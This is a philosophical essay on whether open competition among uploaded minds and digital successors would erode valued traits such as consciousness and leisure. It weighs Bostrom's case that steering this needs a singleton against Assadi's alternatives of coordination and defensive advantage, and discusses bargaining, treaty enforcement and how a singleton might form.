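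Hanson (2022) raises a more general doubt in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, where he disputes MacAskill's claim that immortal machines could keep their values indefinitely. He observes that firms, cities and nations can outlast all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die of old age either, but it changes and "rots". The Eudaimonian plan seems especially vulnerable to such changes, because for billions of years the probes would behave almost exactly like Locusts. A lineage that had lost the instruction to produce happy lives would do just as well in the race, and perhaps nobody would notice the loss until the race was over.

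Settlers must also be able to keep their territory. If attackers can easily seize a settled star system, its owners must keep devoting resources to weapons and may never be able to use them for concerts instead. Even if settlers are safe from one another, competition could resume when they meet another civilisation. Shulman assumes in his example that the universe is otherwise uninhabited, whereas Hanson thinks that any power dominating Earth's civilisation would face expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Assadi mentions that cosmic expansion will cut groups of galaxies off from each other in tens of billions of years, which would permanently end the competition between them, but he is unsure whether people would give up present consumption for something so far in the future.

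In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the general principle that agents with good values can copy any strategy that works for others, known as the *strategy-stealing assumption*. It could fail because good agents may refuse to lie or steal, or may have fragile biological humans to protect. They may also stop to ask whether a profitable strategy causes suffering, while a rival goes ahead without asking.

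Locusts are also a difficulty because nobody can bargain with them. A rival that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips would rather not burn them, so it has a reason to accept a truce. Locusts want each galaxy only as a means of reaching the next. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that leaving Locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the value in expectation, and added that serious countermeasures would be necessary if defenders in space did not have enough of an advantage over attackers. This is one person's guess, but it shows that someone can take Locusts seriously and still expect most of the value to survive.

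### Patient egoists

Patient agents aren't necessarily kind. In *The Future of Darwinism*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2013) grants that altruists who plan strategically might keep some power, but he doubts that they would displace egoists who do the same. Companies and rich people already have a lot of influence over governments, and he doesn't see how caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace them. If advanced AI becomes the main source of power, rich egoists will invest in it too. And an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason as any altruist to think about the distant future.

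Tomasik's default guess is that the mix of egoists and altruists among the powerful will roughly resemble the mix among today's elites, partly because he distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change. It is often easy, he thinks, to argue convincingly for opposite conclusions. But he also expects much of today's altruism to disappear, because it comes from emotions that are by-products of evolution, and renewed competition could eliminate them.

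*Should we expect the future to be good* criticises Christiano's argument by adding fanatics, who may care intensely about the distant future and have terrible plans for it. In its model, each group's share of the population changes according to how its growth rate compares with the average. Altruists start at 1% with a growth rate of 1.5, a fanatical group starts at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The altruists' share rises to just over 20%, then falls while the fanatics' share keeps rising.

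These rates are invented, and the critique concedes that no fanatical group is likely to outgrow the altruists forever. But it describes as equally implausible the idea that altruists would always outgrow every fanatical group. It also argues that people who care about the whole future and know how little they understand may hesitate to take drastic action, and that less scrupulous people won't.

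Even without fanatics, altruists may pay too little towards the future they want. Bostrom imagines a million people who all want worthwhile lives to exist long after them. Each person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else, and the worthwhile lives disappear.

Christiano's argument gives good reason to doubt that competition must drive altruism to zero, but little reason to expect altruists to gain on everybody else, because selection for patience favours patient people whatever their goals. If selection works as he describes, the altruists' eventual share will depend mostly on how common they were among the patient and powerful at the start. Christiano expected a mixture of humanity's long-term wishes to be perhaps ten times worse than his own values, as judged by those values. If his values would lead to the best feasible future, the mixture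 would score about 0.1.

### Lives of hard work

Another defence of open evolution is that the winners may have good lives even if nobody planned it. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", which this discussion has called uploads. Most are copies of a small number of extremely productive people. Wages fall to subsistence, as they would in the upload city, and a typical em works most of its waking hours. Some copies exist for only a few hours, to do a single job.

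A subsistence wage might be less bad for ems than it has been for humans. A farm labourer on such a wage was often cold, hungry and ill, but an em can pay for its hardware and electricity and has no body that can starve. Pleasant surroundings are software, which costs little to copy, so an em can spend its short breaks in a virtual palace. It is also likely to be a copy of someone who loved working. The resident of the upload city who deleted her wish for leisure may enjoy her days more than neighbours who still want time off.

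Writers on the future disagree about how good such lives would be. Assadi cites Hanson's book and replies to it by the economist Bryan Caplan and the essayist Scott Alexander, but leaves the question open. He says competition could make digital workers more focused, either by giving them more joy in their work or by making them more afraid of underperforming.

Much depends on whether joy or fear produces more output for the same cost. Employers who compete on price will copy the better worker, whatever it feels like to be that worker. If frightened ems produce even 1% more than cheerful ones, they could take over the workforce as the workaholics did. Cheerful ems would take over in the same way if they were more productive. People do work well at things they love, but that is evidence about unedited human brains. Tomasik suspects that suffering plays an important part in rapid learning, which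 would be a reason to expect fear to be more productive.

The ems in Hanson's book are also still recognisably human, and he expects their era to be short, perhaps only a year or two of calendar time. If competition continues after that, it can change whatever made their lives good.

Good lives could also fall well short of the best use of the same resources. Suppose a block of hardware can support either 1,000 ems whose lives are each worth 1 unit of wellbeing, or 100 slower and more leisured ems whose lives are each worth 20. The leisured arrangement contains 2,000 units of wellbeing, twice as much as the crowded one. But competition would fill the hardware with workers as long as an extra copy could pay for itself, regardless of wellbeing. It would only be by luck that the crowded arrangement contained more wellbeing, as it could with different numbers.

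### Whether consciousness pays

If uploads are conscious at all, they will be conscious from the start, so the question is whether they would lose their consciousness under competition. A trait can last under selection if it gives a competitive advantage, if nobody can separate it from something else that does, or if it brings no disadvantage.

Tomasik's account of how consciousness evolved suggests that consciousness might be useful. Early organisms followed fixed rules, while later ones learned from experience and had to weigh hunger against cold or danger. Eventually some could imagine falling off a cliff and so stay away from the edge. He thinks organisms became more conscious as these abilities developed. Uploads will also need to learn, weigh alternatives and imagine consequences, so perhaps selection for good planning would preserve consciousness.

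Planning might not require consciousness. If consciousness is a certain kind of information processing, and planning well requires that kind, then every competent planner will be conscious. If it depends instead on some detail of how human brains do the processing, a design that uses fewer resources could plan equally well and feel nothing. ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, a 2025 podcast interview with Carlsmith, discusses the underlying questions, including whether a mind could survive the replacement of its physical parts and what behaviour can reveal about experience. In his talk, Carlsmith compared consciousness to holidays that a demanding employer grants only as far as they help the work.

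Consciousness might also survive because it requires no extra resources. Uploads can copy themselves exactly, so a useless trait wouldn't decay as it does in animals. Cave fish might have kept their eyes if they could copy themselves exactly. But consciousness would have to require extremely few extra resources. Suppose that unconscious workers need slightly less hardware and leave 0.1% more copies per generation. By the same calculation as for the workaholics, they would go from 0.1% of the population to 99.9% in about 13,800 generations, or 38 years with daily copying.

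Even if competition preserved consciousness, the experiences it preserved might be unpleasant. Pain is a conscious experience, and according to Tomasik it evolved because it teaches animals what to avoid. If consciousness is useful, we have some reason to expect that the future will contain conscious beings, but their lives could still be unpleasant.

### Whether cooperation pays

The case for cooperation is stronger, because its mechanism is well understood and its record is long. When creatures deal with each other repeatedly, those that return favours tend to outcompete purely selfish neighbours. Tomasik points out that single cells joined to form bodies, that some ants live in supercolonies whose workers help queens they are not related to, and that people built tribes, cities and nations.

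A simple game shows why. Suppose two traders each gain 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a trader who cheats an honest partner gains 5 and leaves the partner with nothing. Let p be the chance that they will meet again after each deal. If an honest trader never trusts a cheat a second time, honesty pays at least as well as cheating when:

3 / (1 − p) ≥ 5 + p / (1 − p)

This holds when p is at least one half. Agents that live for millions of years and keep perfect records should often meet that condition.

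Advanced agents might do better still. Bostrom considers a general war for resources and finds it far from clear that the eudaemonic agents would die out. They need not all be on one side, and rival coalitions would bargain for allies. If agents could prove that they had committed themselves permanently, some eudaemonic agents would probably make a good deal with the coalition that went on to win, and their partners could not betray them afterwards. Bostrom regards this as a wasteful and dangerous route to security. The victorious alliance would also in effect be a singleton, so this is an odd argument for leaving evolution open.

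The mechanism also protects only those who can do something in return. If one trader has to keep dealing with the other even after being cheated, the other gains 5 each time by cheating and only 3 by being honest, so he gains more by cheating whatever the value of p. Tomasik accordingly expects reciprocity among powerful agents to persist and even intensify, but is unsure whether compassion for animals and other powerless beings will remain. He thinks it will probably fade if growth eventually returns most agents to subsistence.

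Cooperation may therefore prevent much waste and fighting among the strong, but it doesn't determine how they use the resources this saves. For example, two companies could keep every promise to each other while both using frightened ems as workers.

### Successors with other values

All of these arguments use people's current values as the standard for the future. One could instead accept that our descendants will care about different things and deny that this is a loss. People don't usually think it a catastrophe if their grandchildren have unfamiliar tastes. Tomasik expects some people to welcome future changes in values as moral progress and others to be horrified.

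Hanson's objections to MacAskill lend this view some support. MacAskill would like institutions that limit competition between values and leave time for a "long reflection" on what a good society would be. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past or will in future. He suspects that many people who favour limits believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose (he acknowledges MacAskill is more modest). He also guesses that a central power able to regulate competition would make everyone's values converge much faster than competition would.

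One argument for trusting our successors comes from the history of farming. Few people today wish that foragers had stopped it, and a ban on All-Work-And-No-Fun minds might look equally narrow-minded to those who come later.

Bostrom replies that winning a competition doesn't make the winner worthy. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but that wouldn't make their victory good. He adds that fitness depends partly on how a society is organised. In the upload city, a tax on minds without leisure could make the music lovers the fittest residents, and repealing it could make them the least fit, but it would be strange if either change affected their moral worth.

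This refutes the idea that success confers worth, but a defender of successors need not hold it. She can say that successors would have worth because they would be conscious, curious and attached to one another, even if they had no interest in music. This is compatible with Bostrom's view, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon, and says that the value of alien kinds of mind may depend on exactly what they are like. Someone who agrees should judge each kind of successor by the lives it would lead, and some may deserve a warm welcome.

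But competition doesn't apply that test. Christiano worries about a world full of minds that crave survival and feel no joy. Self-interest would give them no reason to change, because they don't want joy. Assadi considers the possibility that future people will discover objective moral facts, as they discover facts about physics. In that case, successors who disagreed with us might know better. But competition could easily punish people for finding a correct moral theory, because following it might mean giving up something profitable, whereas a correct physical theory helps people build rockets.

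The comparison with foragers also has a selection problem, like the evolutionary record. The people who approve of farming today are descended from farmers, and farming societies helped form the values they judge it by. Any surviving successors who care about such things will probably approve of the process that produced them too. The comparison is a good reason to be humble about particular tastes, but it gives us little reason to assume that whatever comes next will be worth having.

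### Some value or most of it

The defences differ greatly in how much value they would save. If value grows in proportion to resources put to good use, the value patient altruists secure is roughly their final share of resources multiplied by the fraction of that share they haven't used up in the race. If they hold half of the reachable universe and have used up a fifth of their half, the future scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, provided the other half has zero rather than negative value. If they hold only 1% and have used up the same fraction, it scores 0.008.

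Christiano suggests that altruists might create most of the world's value even with 1% of its resources. That could be true even if the future achieved only a tiny part of its potential value. If the altruists' 1% produced nine-tenths of all the value, the whole future would still score only about 0.009 on the same assumptions.

Ending up with a small share of resources is less of a loss on a moral view that puts a low limit on how much value is possible. Bostrom also allows that competitors without eudaemonic traits, such as robots that own property and feel nothing, could benefit eudaemonic agents if they added enough to total wealth.

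Productive consciousness and reciprocal cooperation make a completely empty future less likely, but neither favours the best use of resources. Ems could add a great deal of value if they enjoy their work, but could make the future worse than an empty one if they work from fear. Expecting open competition to produce most of the attainable value requires believing either that patient people with good values will hold most of the power at the start, or that whoever wins will use the stars about as well as those people would have.

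## How evolution could be steered, and whether steering needs a singleton

People have a reason to interfere with selection if they doubt that good and patient people will hold most of the power, or that whoever wins will use the stars well. In his 2004 essay, Bostrom considers whether a society could stop harmful variants from arising or change the fitness function, which relates an agent's traits to how fast it and its copies multiply. He concludes that only changing the fitness function could work, and that only a singleton could do it. His case against relying on prevention is strong. Whether steering needs a singleton depends on how broadly one defines "singleton", and on whether a small power can defend itself against a much larger one.

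### Stopping harmful variants from arising

Copying errors are the easiest source of new variants to control, since uploads can check their copies. Bostrom adds that engineers could encrypt the control systems of self-replicating machines so that a random change would almost certainly destroy the machine, and that parents who had stayed biological could screen their embryos.

Changes that come from learning, enhancement or recombined modules are much harder to prevent. Two modules that are harmless separately may behave unexpectedly when connected. An upload who installs a new emotion may end up with aims she didn't foresee, and a book may persuade an ordinary upload that leisure is a waste of time. To rule all this out, the upload city would have to ban enhancement, self-experimentation and any reorganisation of society. Bostrom calls the result a "fossilized world" and considers it undesirable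 in itself.

Prevention would also come too late, because some of the first people to upload would already have the preferences it is meant to prevent. The SL4 participant who looked forward to becoming an All-Work-And-No-Fun mind is an example. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way of removing such people from the population.

Imperfect prevention gains little time. Suppose the ratio of workaholics to everyone else doubles every week. A screening programme that catches 99.9% of workaholics at the start cuts their number by a factor of a thousand. Ten doublings multiply the ratio by 1,024, so the programme delays their takeover by about ten weeks. Catching 99.9999% delays it by about twenty weeks, as long as at least one workaholic gets through.

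Bostrom therefore gives prevention a supporting role, for clear, specific harms that can be stopped ethically and with few resources. His example is a law against building powerful artificial intelligences whose goals are hostile to human values.

### Changing what succeeds

The city could instead let new variants appear but influence how well they do. The crudest way would be to ban outsourcing, which would be wasteful because hired modules do many jobs better than a whole mind can. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Suppose that hiring a module to do her accounts saves a resident 100 units a year, and hiring one to choose her friends saves her 3. A ban would lose her both savings. With a yearly tax of 10 units per module, she would still outsource her accounts but would choose her own friends. The city could then adjust the rate until eudaemonic residents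 were no longer outcompeted.

Property rules are another way to steer evolution. An accounting module might be allowed to sell its services but not to own hardware, so it could never rent hardware to the people who hire it. The city could also enforce everyone's existing property rights and ban only the most dangerous types, such as minds with psychopathic tendencies.

Subsidies need careful design if people can copy themselves. Bostrom points out that a guaranteed minimum income for uploads would quickly become unaffordable if they could reproduce without limit, however fast the economy grew. A per-person subsidy for music lovers would have the same flaw, because one music lover could make a thousand copies of herself and each copy could collect a payment. The city would have to limit copying or divide a fixed sum among everyone who qualified.

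Steering evolution would not require suppressing every agent that lacks eudaemonic traits, since unfeeling machines might add enough wealth to leave everyone better off. Bostrom's goal is to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to keep that total from falling to zero. If such machines made a city's economy ten times larger while the eudaemonic share fell from 100% to 20%, eudaemonic residents would have twice as much as before. However, the machines would own four times as much as the residents, whose wealth would be safe only if the law continued to protect it.

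### Why a free market would give too little protection

It is not obvious that eudaemonic life needs a subsidy, since people who love music can spend their own money on it and governments don't normally tax investment to make people enjoy themselves sooner. But Bostrom thinks a free market would under-protect eudaemonic life because of theft, drifting preferences and free-riding.

Theft could be a coup or a long series of small robberies. Rich outsourcers could also steal legally by influencing governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they take because they are less productive. Even perfect law enforcement would not cover the stars that nobody owns yet.

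Preferences can drift even when neither type multiplies faster. Suppose that in each generation one eudaemonic upload in a thousand loses interest in everything but work, and nobody changes in the other direction. After 1,000 generations, 37% of the original eudaemonic share remains, and after 5,000 less than 1% does. With daily copying, 5,000 generations take under 14 years. To keep the share from falling, at least as many agents would have to change back as lose interest.

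Free-riding, which came up earlier among altruists, occurs when people all want worthwhile lives to continue but leave it to others to pay. Suppose each of a million residents would give 100 units to guarantee that such lives continue, and a conservation fund could guarantee it with one unit from each. If one resident's unit raises the chance of success by one in a million, it is worth only 0.0001 units to her, so she keeps it. Everyone else reasons the same way, so each resident loses something worth 99 units more than it would have cost her. Making the contribution compulsory would solve the problem.

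These reasons support different remedies. Theft is mainly an argument for better enforcement of property rights. Drift is a problem for taxes as well, since a subsidy rewards people for staying eudaemonic but can't guarantee that they will want to. Free-riding is the best argument for a subsidy, because it would occur even if nobody stole and nobody changed. But free-riding applies only to what people want for the world in general. A resident who wants to keep playing the piano gets the whole benefit of paying for it, so a market would protect her own music for as long as she could afford it. The market would do much less for pianists a million years from now, unless enough of the patient altruists discussed earlier were saving on their behalf.

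### Selection one level up

A tax works only where the government can enforce it. Suppose outsourcers and eudaemonic agents under one government start with equal wealth, which grows by 5% a year for the outsourcers and 4% for the eudaemonic agents. Without intervention, the eudaemonic share falls from half to about 0.007% in a thousand years. If the government instead transfers 0.5% of the outsourcers' wealth to the eudaemonic agents each year, both groups' wealth grows at 4.5% and each keeps half of the total indefinitely.

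Next door is a rival of the same initial size, populated only by outsourcers, that has no such policy and grows at 5%. The relative size of the steered power after a thousand years is:

(1.045 / 1.05)^1000 ≈ 0.0085

The steered power falls to half its rival's size in about 145 years, and after a thousand years it is less than 1% as large. It has stopped selection among its own residents, but selection now acts between the two powers. Bostrom argues that powers which maximise their economic output will marginalise or destroy those that don't, or force them to give up their eudaemonic policies. If uploads grew by these percentages every week instead of every year, the gap would grow as wide in only 19 years.

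The policy may not even last that long. Bostrom notes that a power that could foresee its own decline might cut back its eudaemonic activities immediately. A council that had read the calculation above could repeal the transfer in its first year, long before the rival had any real advantage.

He allows one exception, for policies that also maximise the power's total productivity. If a power's music lovers made everyone else more inventive, for example, subsidising them might not reduce its productivity. But such a power would have a reason to keep its music lovers anyway, so steering is needed only where it reduces productivity.

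### Government, agreement or defence

Assadi lists three barriers, any of which could stop this competition between powers from deciding the outcome: world government, strong multilateral coordination and a strong defensive advantage.

Guive Assadi adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state to define a *world government* as an organisation that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence across all of human civilisation, including any part in space. It could ban a practice that gives military or economic advantages but has bad long-run effects, and the steered power's rival could no longer opt out of the transfer. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he adds that such a government could assign property rights in space, so that territory wouldn't automatically go to whoever gave up the most to get it. He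 says he has little insight into how it would police space. It would also have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, competition could still shape most of the future.

A *strong defensive advantage* lets each power ignore its rivals, so relative size is a poor guide to survival. Assadi points out in the interview that North Korea is about a twentieth as rich as South Korea but survives because it has nuclear weapons and, before that, had artillery aimed at Seoul. A steered power with 1% of its rival's wealth might survive the same way.

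A steered power with perfect defences can survive and still end up with almost none of the territory. Suppose it and a rival each hold 500 star systems, and a million more are unclaimed. If the rival takes all the unclaimed systems, the steered power keeps its 500, which is about 0.05% of the total. That may be enough on a moral view that puts a low ceiling on value. On a view without such a ceiling, a defensive advantage saves most of the value only if good powers already own most of the territory when the advantage appears.

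*Strong multilateral coordination* means that the powers agree on limits and enforce them without a common ruler. Bostrom could reply that an agreement strong enough to last is itself a singleton, since his definition includes a stable alliance of leading powers and even a self-enforcing moral code. Assadi concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. For example, he can't tell whether Weber's definition would count the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, as one state or several.

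So the disagreement about coordination is largely about what "singleton" means. On the broad definition, Bostrom's claim is close to true if the goal is to steer the whole of civilisation. But it is no reason to think anyone must have a monopoly on force, which is what many people take "singleton" to mean. His claim is too strong if the goal is only to preserve a eudaemonic way of life somewhere, because good defences could be enough.

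### What an agreement between rivals would need

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that only a state can stop people from ruining a resource they share. Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel Prize in economics, found many communities that had protected shared resources without one. Assadi describes her example of Alanya, a fishing community in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them, then each moved one spot along every day. The fishers didn't need police to enforce the rules, because anyone who found someone else in his spot had good reason to complain.

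The two powers in the example could make a similar bargain, in which both adopt the transfer and grow at 4.5%. Either could cheat by dropping the transfer, but after ten years it would be only about 5% larger than its partner, which could then drop the transfer too. Such an agreement might be fairly stable, provided each side can see how fast the other is growing. Cheating would be harder to detect than it is on a fishing boat, because a power could run a billion undeclared uploads in a data centre inside an asteroid.

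Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, examines why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach bargains that would benefit both sides. War is destructive, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He finds that the main obstacles are private information that each side has a reason to misrepresent and the inability to make binding commitments.

Powell (2006) describes how private information leads to a trade-off between risk and return. Suppose that the steered power and its rival dispute 100 star systems, and that a war would cost each side the equivalent of 10. The rival may be strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance, and the steered power doesn't know which. A strong rival expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a war, so it will accept an offer of 60 but nothing lower. A weak one will accept 30. If the steered power offers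 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If it offers 30, it keeps 70 when the rival is weak, but when the rival is strong there is a war, from which it expects only 30 − 10 = 20. If it believes there is a 60% chance that the rival is weak, the low offer is worth:

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50

The steered power therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 40% chance of a war that full information would have prevented. A strong rival can't prove its strength by announcing it, because a weak one would say the same.

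A power that proves its strength to others can also weaken itself. Assadi says in the interview that Russian microphones in the Pentagon would probably increase trust between Russia and the United States, but would also make the United States much weaker. One possible remedy is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A power might prove that its registered population was within the agreed limits while keeping its designs secret. The proof would not reveal unregistered hardware, so inspectors would still have to look for it. Most countries let the Red Cross operate on their territory in wartime because they regard it as neutral, and Assadi suggests that weapons inspectors might one day earn similar trust.

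The commitment problem can remain even when both sides know everything. Suppose both agree that one side would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed territory accordingly. Assadi observes that the stronger side might use its new territory to become even stronger and then make further demands.

The same problem could cause a war between the steered power and its rival while they are equally strong. The steered power knows that it will be half its rival's size within 145 years, so it has a reason to attack now. The rival would like to prevent an attack by promising concessions for the next thousand years. Fearon argues that rational states fight preventive wars because such promises are not credible, and that unequal growth alone does not explain these wars.

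Depositing money with a third party is one way to make a promise credible. Assadi cites a proposal by the political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing an environmental treaty should deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke it. If a power would gain 100 units by breaking a treaty and others would catch it 80% of the time, the deposit has to exceed 125 units to deter it. A partial precedent is the joint commission that the United States and Iran set up after the Iranian revolution, which settled claims out of frozen Iranian assets. Assadi recalls that it dealt with more than 90% of the claims. Among growing powers, the deposit would have to grow as fast as the gain from breaking the treaty, and whoever held it would have to be safe from a power that wanted it back.

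Rivals might also build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement on their own, but each side would have to trust software that the other had helped to write. Assadi illustrates the danger with the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write programs that look harmless to expert readers but secretly do something else. The 2015 contest imagined two countries dismantling nuclear weapons, and entrants had to write software that appeared to check whether a warhead was real but approved fakes. The winning program could pass an object containing very little fissile material, so a country using it could have kept warheads it claimed to have destroyed. Stricter programming languages might have blocked this trick, but people could still misunderstand what a correct program was supposed to do.

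Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by reading one another's code and rewriting their own so that they cannot break their promises. Assadi thinks this is possible but is not convinced. If such systems resemble today's machine learning models, their code may be hardly more transparent to them than our brains are to us. He also thinks it is too early to be very confident that technology will favour transparency over deception.

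Powers with different values may have a lot to gain from a deal. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a contest for control of the future between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering it contains. If winning everything is worth 100 points to either side and each has an even chance, each side's expected value is 50 points. But the ecologists may care most about variety and large animals, while the welfarists could prevent much of the suffering by removing insects. A deal that gives each side what it cares about most might be worth 60 points to each.

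Some agents would reject any such deal. If an agent thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size, it values half the matter in the universe only a quarter as much as all of it, so it would prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. He also accepts that bargains reflect power, so those with nothing to offer can expect little.

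Wealth may make compromise easier too. A person with $1,000 might risk his life for another $1,000, but hardly anyone with a billion dollars would risk it for a second billion. Assadi cautions that this depends on how modern humans happen to value money. But if open competition drives most agents back to subsistence, they will have less to lose by fighting, so agreeing on limits may become harder the longer they wait.

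### The chance that nobody can steer

Assadi's lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, which came to 0.21 with the figures used earlier, can be written as:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With invented values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, the bound is about 0.25. If there is also a 20% chance that humanity will die out or lose control to AI beforehand, the bound falls to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. To bring the original bound below 0.01 by changing only the last value, one would have to be more than 97% sure of a strong defensive advantage in a world with neither of the other conditions.

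The probabilities have to be conditional because the three conditions affect one another. Strong defences make world conquest harder, so the absence of a world government is some evidence that defence has the advantage. Ignoring this may produce too high a figure.

The bound also rests on the assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent. In the interview, Assadi says he doesn't see how it could be avoided. That is a reasonable judgement, but powers that can't coordinate might still preserve what they value if enough of them were patient. If competition has only a 50% chance of prevailing when the three conditions are absent, the bound of 0.20 falls to 0.10.

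How plausible the assumption is depends on what counts as an evolutionary future. Assadi says in the interview that he is mainly interested in whether anyone can choose, and less in whether people would have liked the result. If nobody can restrain competition by force, by agreement or by ignoring it, then almost by definition nobody can choose. But if the term covers only futures that people would have rejected, the assumption is a much stronger claim and easier to doubt.

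The real probability could also be higher than the bound. A world government makes it possible to steer evolution, but it might do nothing or work on the wrong things.

Even if value erosion is likely, trying to prevent it may achieve little. Assadi measures tractability as the probability of value erosion if nobody tries to prevent it minus the probability if people make the best effort they reasonably can. If that effort reduced the probability from 0.20 to 0.19, for example, the gain would be one percentage point. He suspects that the gain is small compared with what work on more acute risks could achieve, because the stronger the competition, the less anyone's decisions can change the outcome. He also suggests that promoting coordination may be a better approach than promoting a world government, which carries a risk of global tyranny.

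### A singleton first, evolution afterwards

If a singleton forms first and then controls evolution, a resident of the upload city could still try living without leisure and make some copies of herself. The singleton would intervene only if minds like hers began to displace the others.

Distance limits the authority's power to step in. If a harmful variant arises 1,000 light years away, the news takes 1,000 years to reach the centre, and the response takes at least as long to arrive. A variant whose odds doubled every week would have taken over long before then, so every colony would have to enforce the rules itself.

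Bostrom's solution is to give all colonists a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One law would require them to pass this desire on to their descendants and any probes they launched. Another would require them to check each new generation more thoroughly as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero. The singleton could postpone large-scale settlement of space until it knew how to do this.

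The risk has to fall fast enough. Suppose that people found a thousand colonies per century and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of defecting. The expected number of defections is then 0.001 per century, or one every 100,000 years, which is often for a civilisation that might last billions of years. If better checks halve the risk every century, the expected total over all future time is:

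0.001 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.002

The expected number of defections also depends on how many new colonies there are. If the number of new colonies doubled every century while each one's risk of defecting halved, the civilisation would again expect 0.001 defections per century indefinitely.

Postponing settlement works only if everybody waits. A group that leaves early may secure territory that later arrivals can't take from it, so the singleton must be able to stop unauthorised launches until it knows how to keep colonists loyal.

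Rival powers could follow a similar sequence without a single ruler. Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before anyone launches the first self-replicating probes. The parties could assign each faction its own region, or agree on common instructions for every probe, which would remove the incentive to grab more than a fair share. Renegotiating later would be very slow. If delegates from across the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light years wide, sent digital copies of themselves to a congress at its centre, each round of talks would take about 110 million years. Within the Milky Way, a round would take about 100,000 years.

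Both versions require colonists to keep the same goals for an extremely long time. Tomasik doubts that learning minds can do this reliably for billions of years, and expects the values of galaxies that don't communicate to drift apart. As a partial safeguard, he suggests settling every galaxy with a similar mix of factions, so that the factions in each galaxy could watch one another. In Bostrom's version, drifting values would be a problem for the singleton even if no colony meant to rebel.

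### Whether a regulator could recognise the danger

Bostrom does not rely on prevention, partly because nobody can predict what new combinations of modules and abilities will do. This also makes it hard to decide what to tax. The workaholics are easy to describe, but the real threat might be a change that seems useful and whose effects take centuries to appear. Assadi sets this problem aside in his paper, but he says in the interview that choosing the future requires knowing what an action today will mean millions of years from now, which is impossible now and may always be.

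A regulator who changes the fitness function can watch the music lovers' numbers and raise the tax when they fall, so she doesn't have to predict which design will displace them. But she might have little time. A variant that starts as one resident in a million, and whose ratio to the other residents doubles every week, reaches 1% of the population after about 13 weeks and half of it after 20. A regulator who notices it at 1% has less than seven weeks before its members become the majority. By then they may also have the votes or the money to change the tax.

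The regulator must also define what she is protecting. If the city subsidises minds that spend an hour a day on music, selection will favour whatever qualifies at the lowest cost, perhaps workers who play a recording for an hour without listening. If it subsidises consciousness, it will need a test for consciousness, and selection will favour minds that pass the test whether or not they feel anything. She would have to keep revising her definitions, as tax authorities revise rules to close loopholes.

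A limit on the speed of change would require less foresight. The city could rule that the ratio of any lineage's numbers to the rest of the population may grow by no more than 1% a year, whatever the lineage's traits. A lineage that started as one in a million would then need almost 1,400 years to become half the population, giving the others time to learn what it was like. The rule would hold back good variants as much as bad ones, and a lineage might evade it by disguising its copies as unrelated minds. The rule would also slow the whole city down, so the city could keep it only if its rivals agreed to the same limit or couldn't take advantage.

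## How a singleton could form, last and go wrong

A limit on how fast lineages may multiply would be much easier to keep if the city had no rivals. A world of many powers could become a singleton in several ways, some of them peaceful. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what the singleton does with its power and how long it lasts.

### From many powers to one

The powers could agree to unite. Bostrom expects support for a singleton to grow if the problems only a singleton can solve become more pressing, and he thinks a catastrophe could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts at limited world government so far, both followed world wars.

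Countries could also unite without a disaster. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gives the example of the European Union, which grew out of an economic community and has moved perhaps halfway to regional government without any conquest. He imagines other regions copying it and the resulting unions merging. A world environmental agency might also need so much control over each country's economy that it ended up governing. Caplan thought a world government was unlikely soon, because countries had lately been splitting up, but likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries.

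Conquest is the traditional way to unite territory, though a war for the whole world might leave little to rule. A power could also outgrow the others without fighting them. If two powers grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. It does change if growth speeds up as a power gets larger. Suppose that a power's output at time t is 1/(T − t), where T is some future date, and that its rival follows exactly the same path one year later. The leader's output divided by its rival's is then:

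(T + 1 − t) / (T − t)

In this growth pattern, the leader's size would become infinite at date T, though real growth would hit some limit first. Ten years before T, the leader is 10% larger than its rival. One year before, it is twice as large, and five weeks before, it is about eleven times as large. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects that AI could cause accelerating growth of this kind, and that one country or alliance would then become far more powerful than all the others.

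Caplan had already rejected a similar suggestion by Bostrom. He found it highly implausible that, given modern communications, the first country to make a breakthrough could keep it to itself for long enough. His objection is strongest when the lead consists of knowledge that rivals can steal, rather than factories and data centres that they would have to build.

A singleton could also form if values converged until the whole world shared a moral code. This is the gentlest route, but it is hard to aim for because nobody can arrange for everyone to agree.

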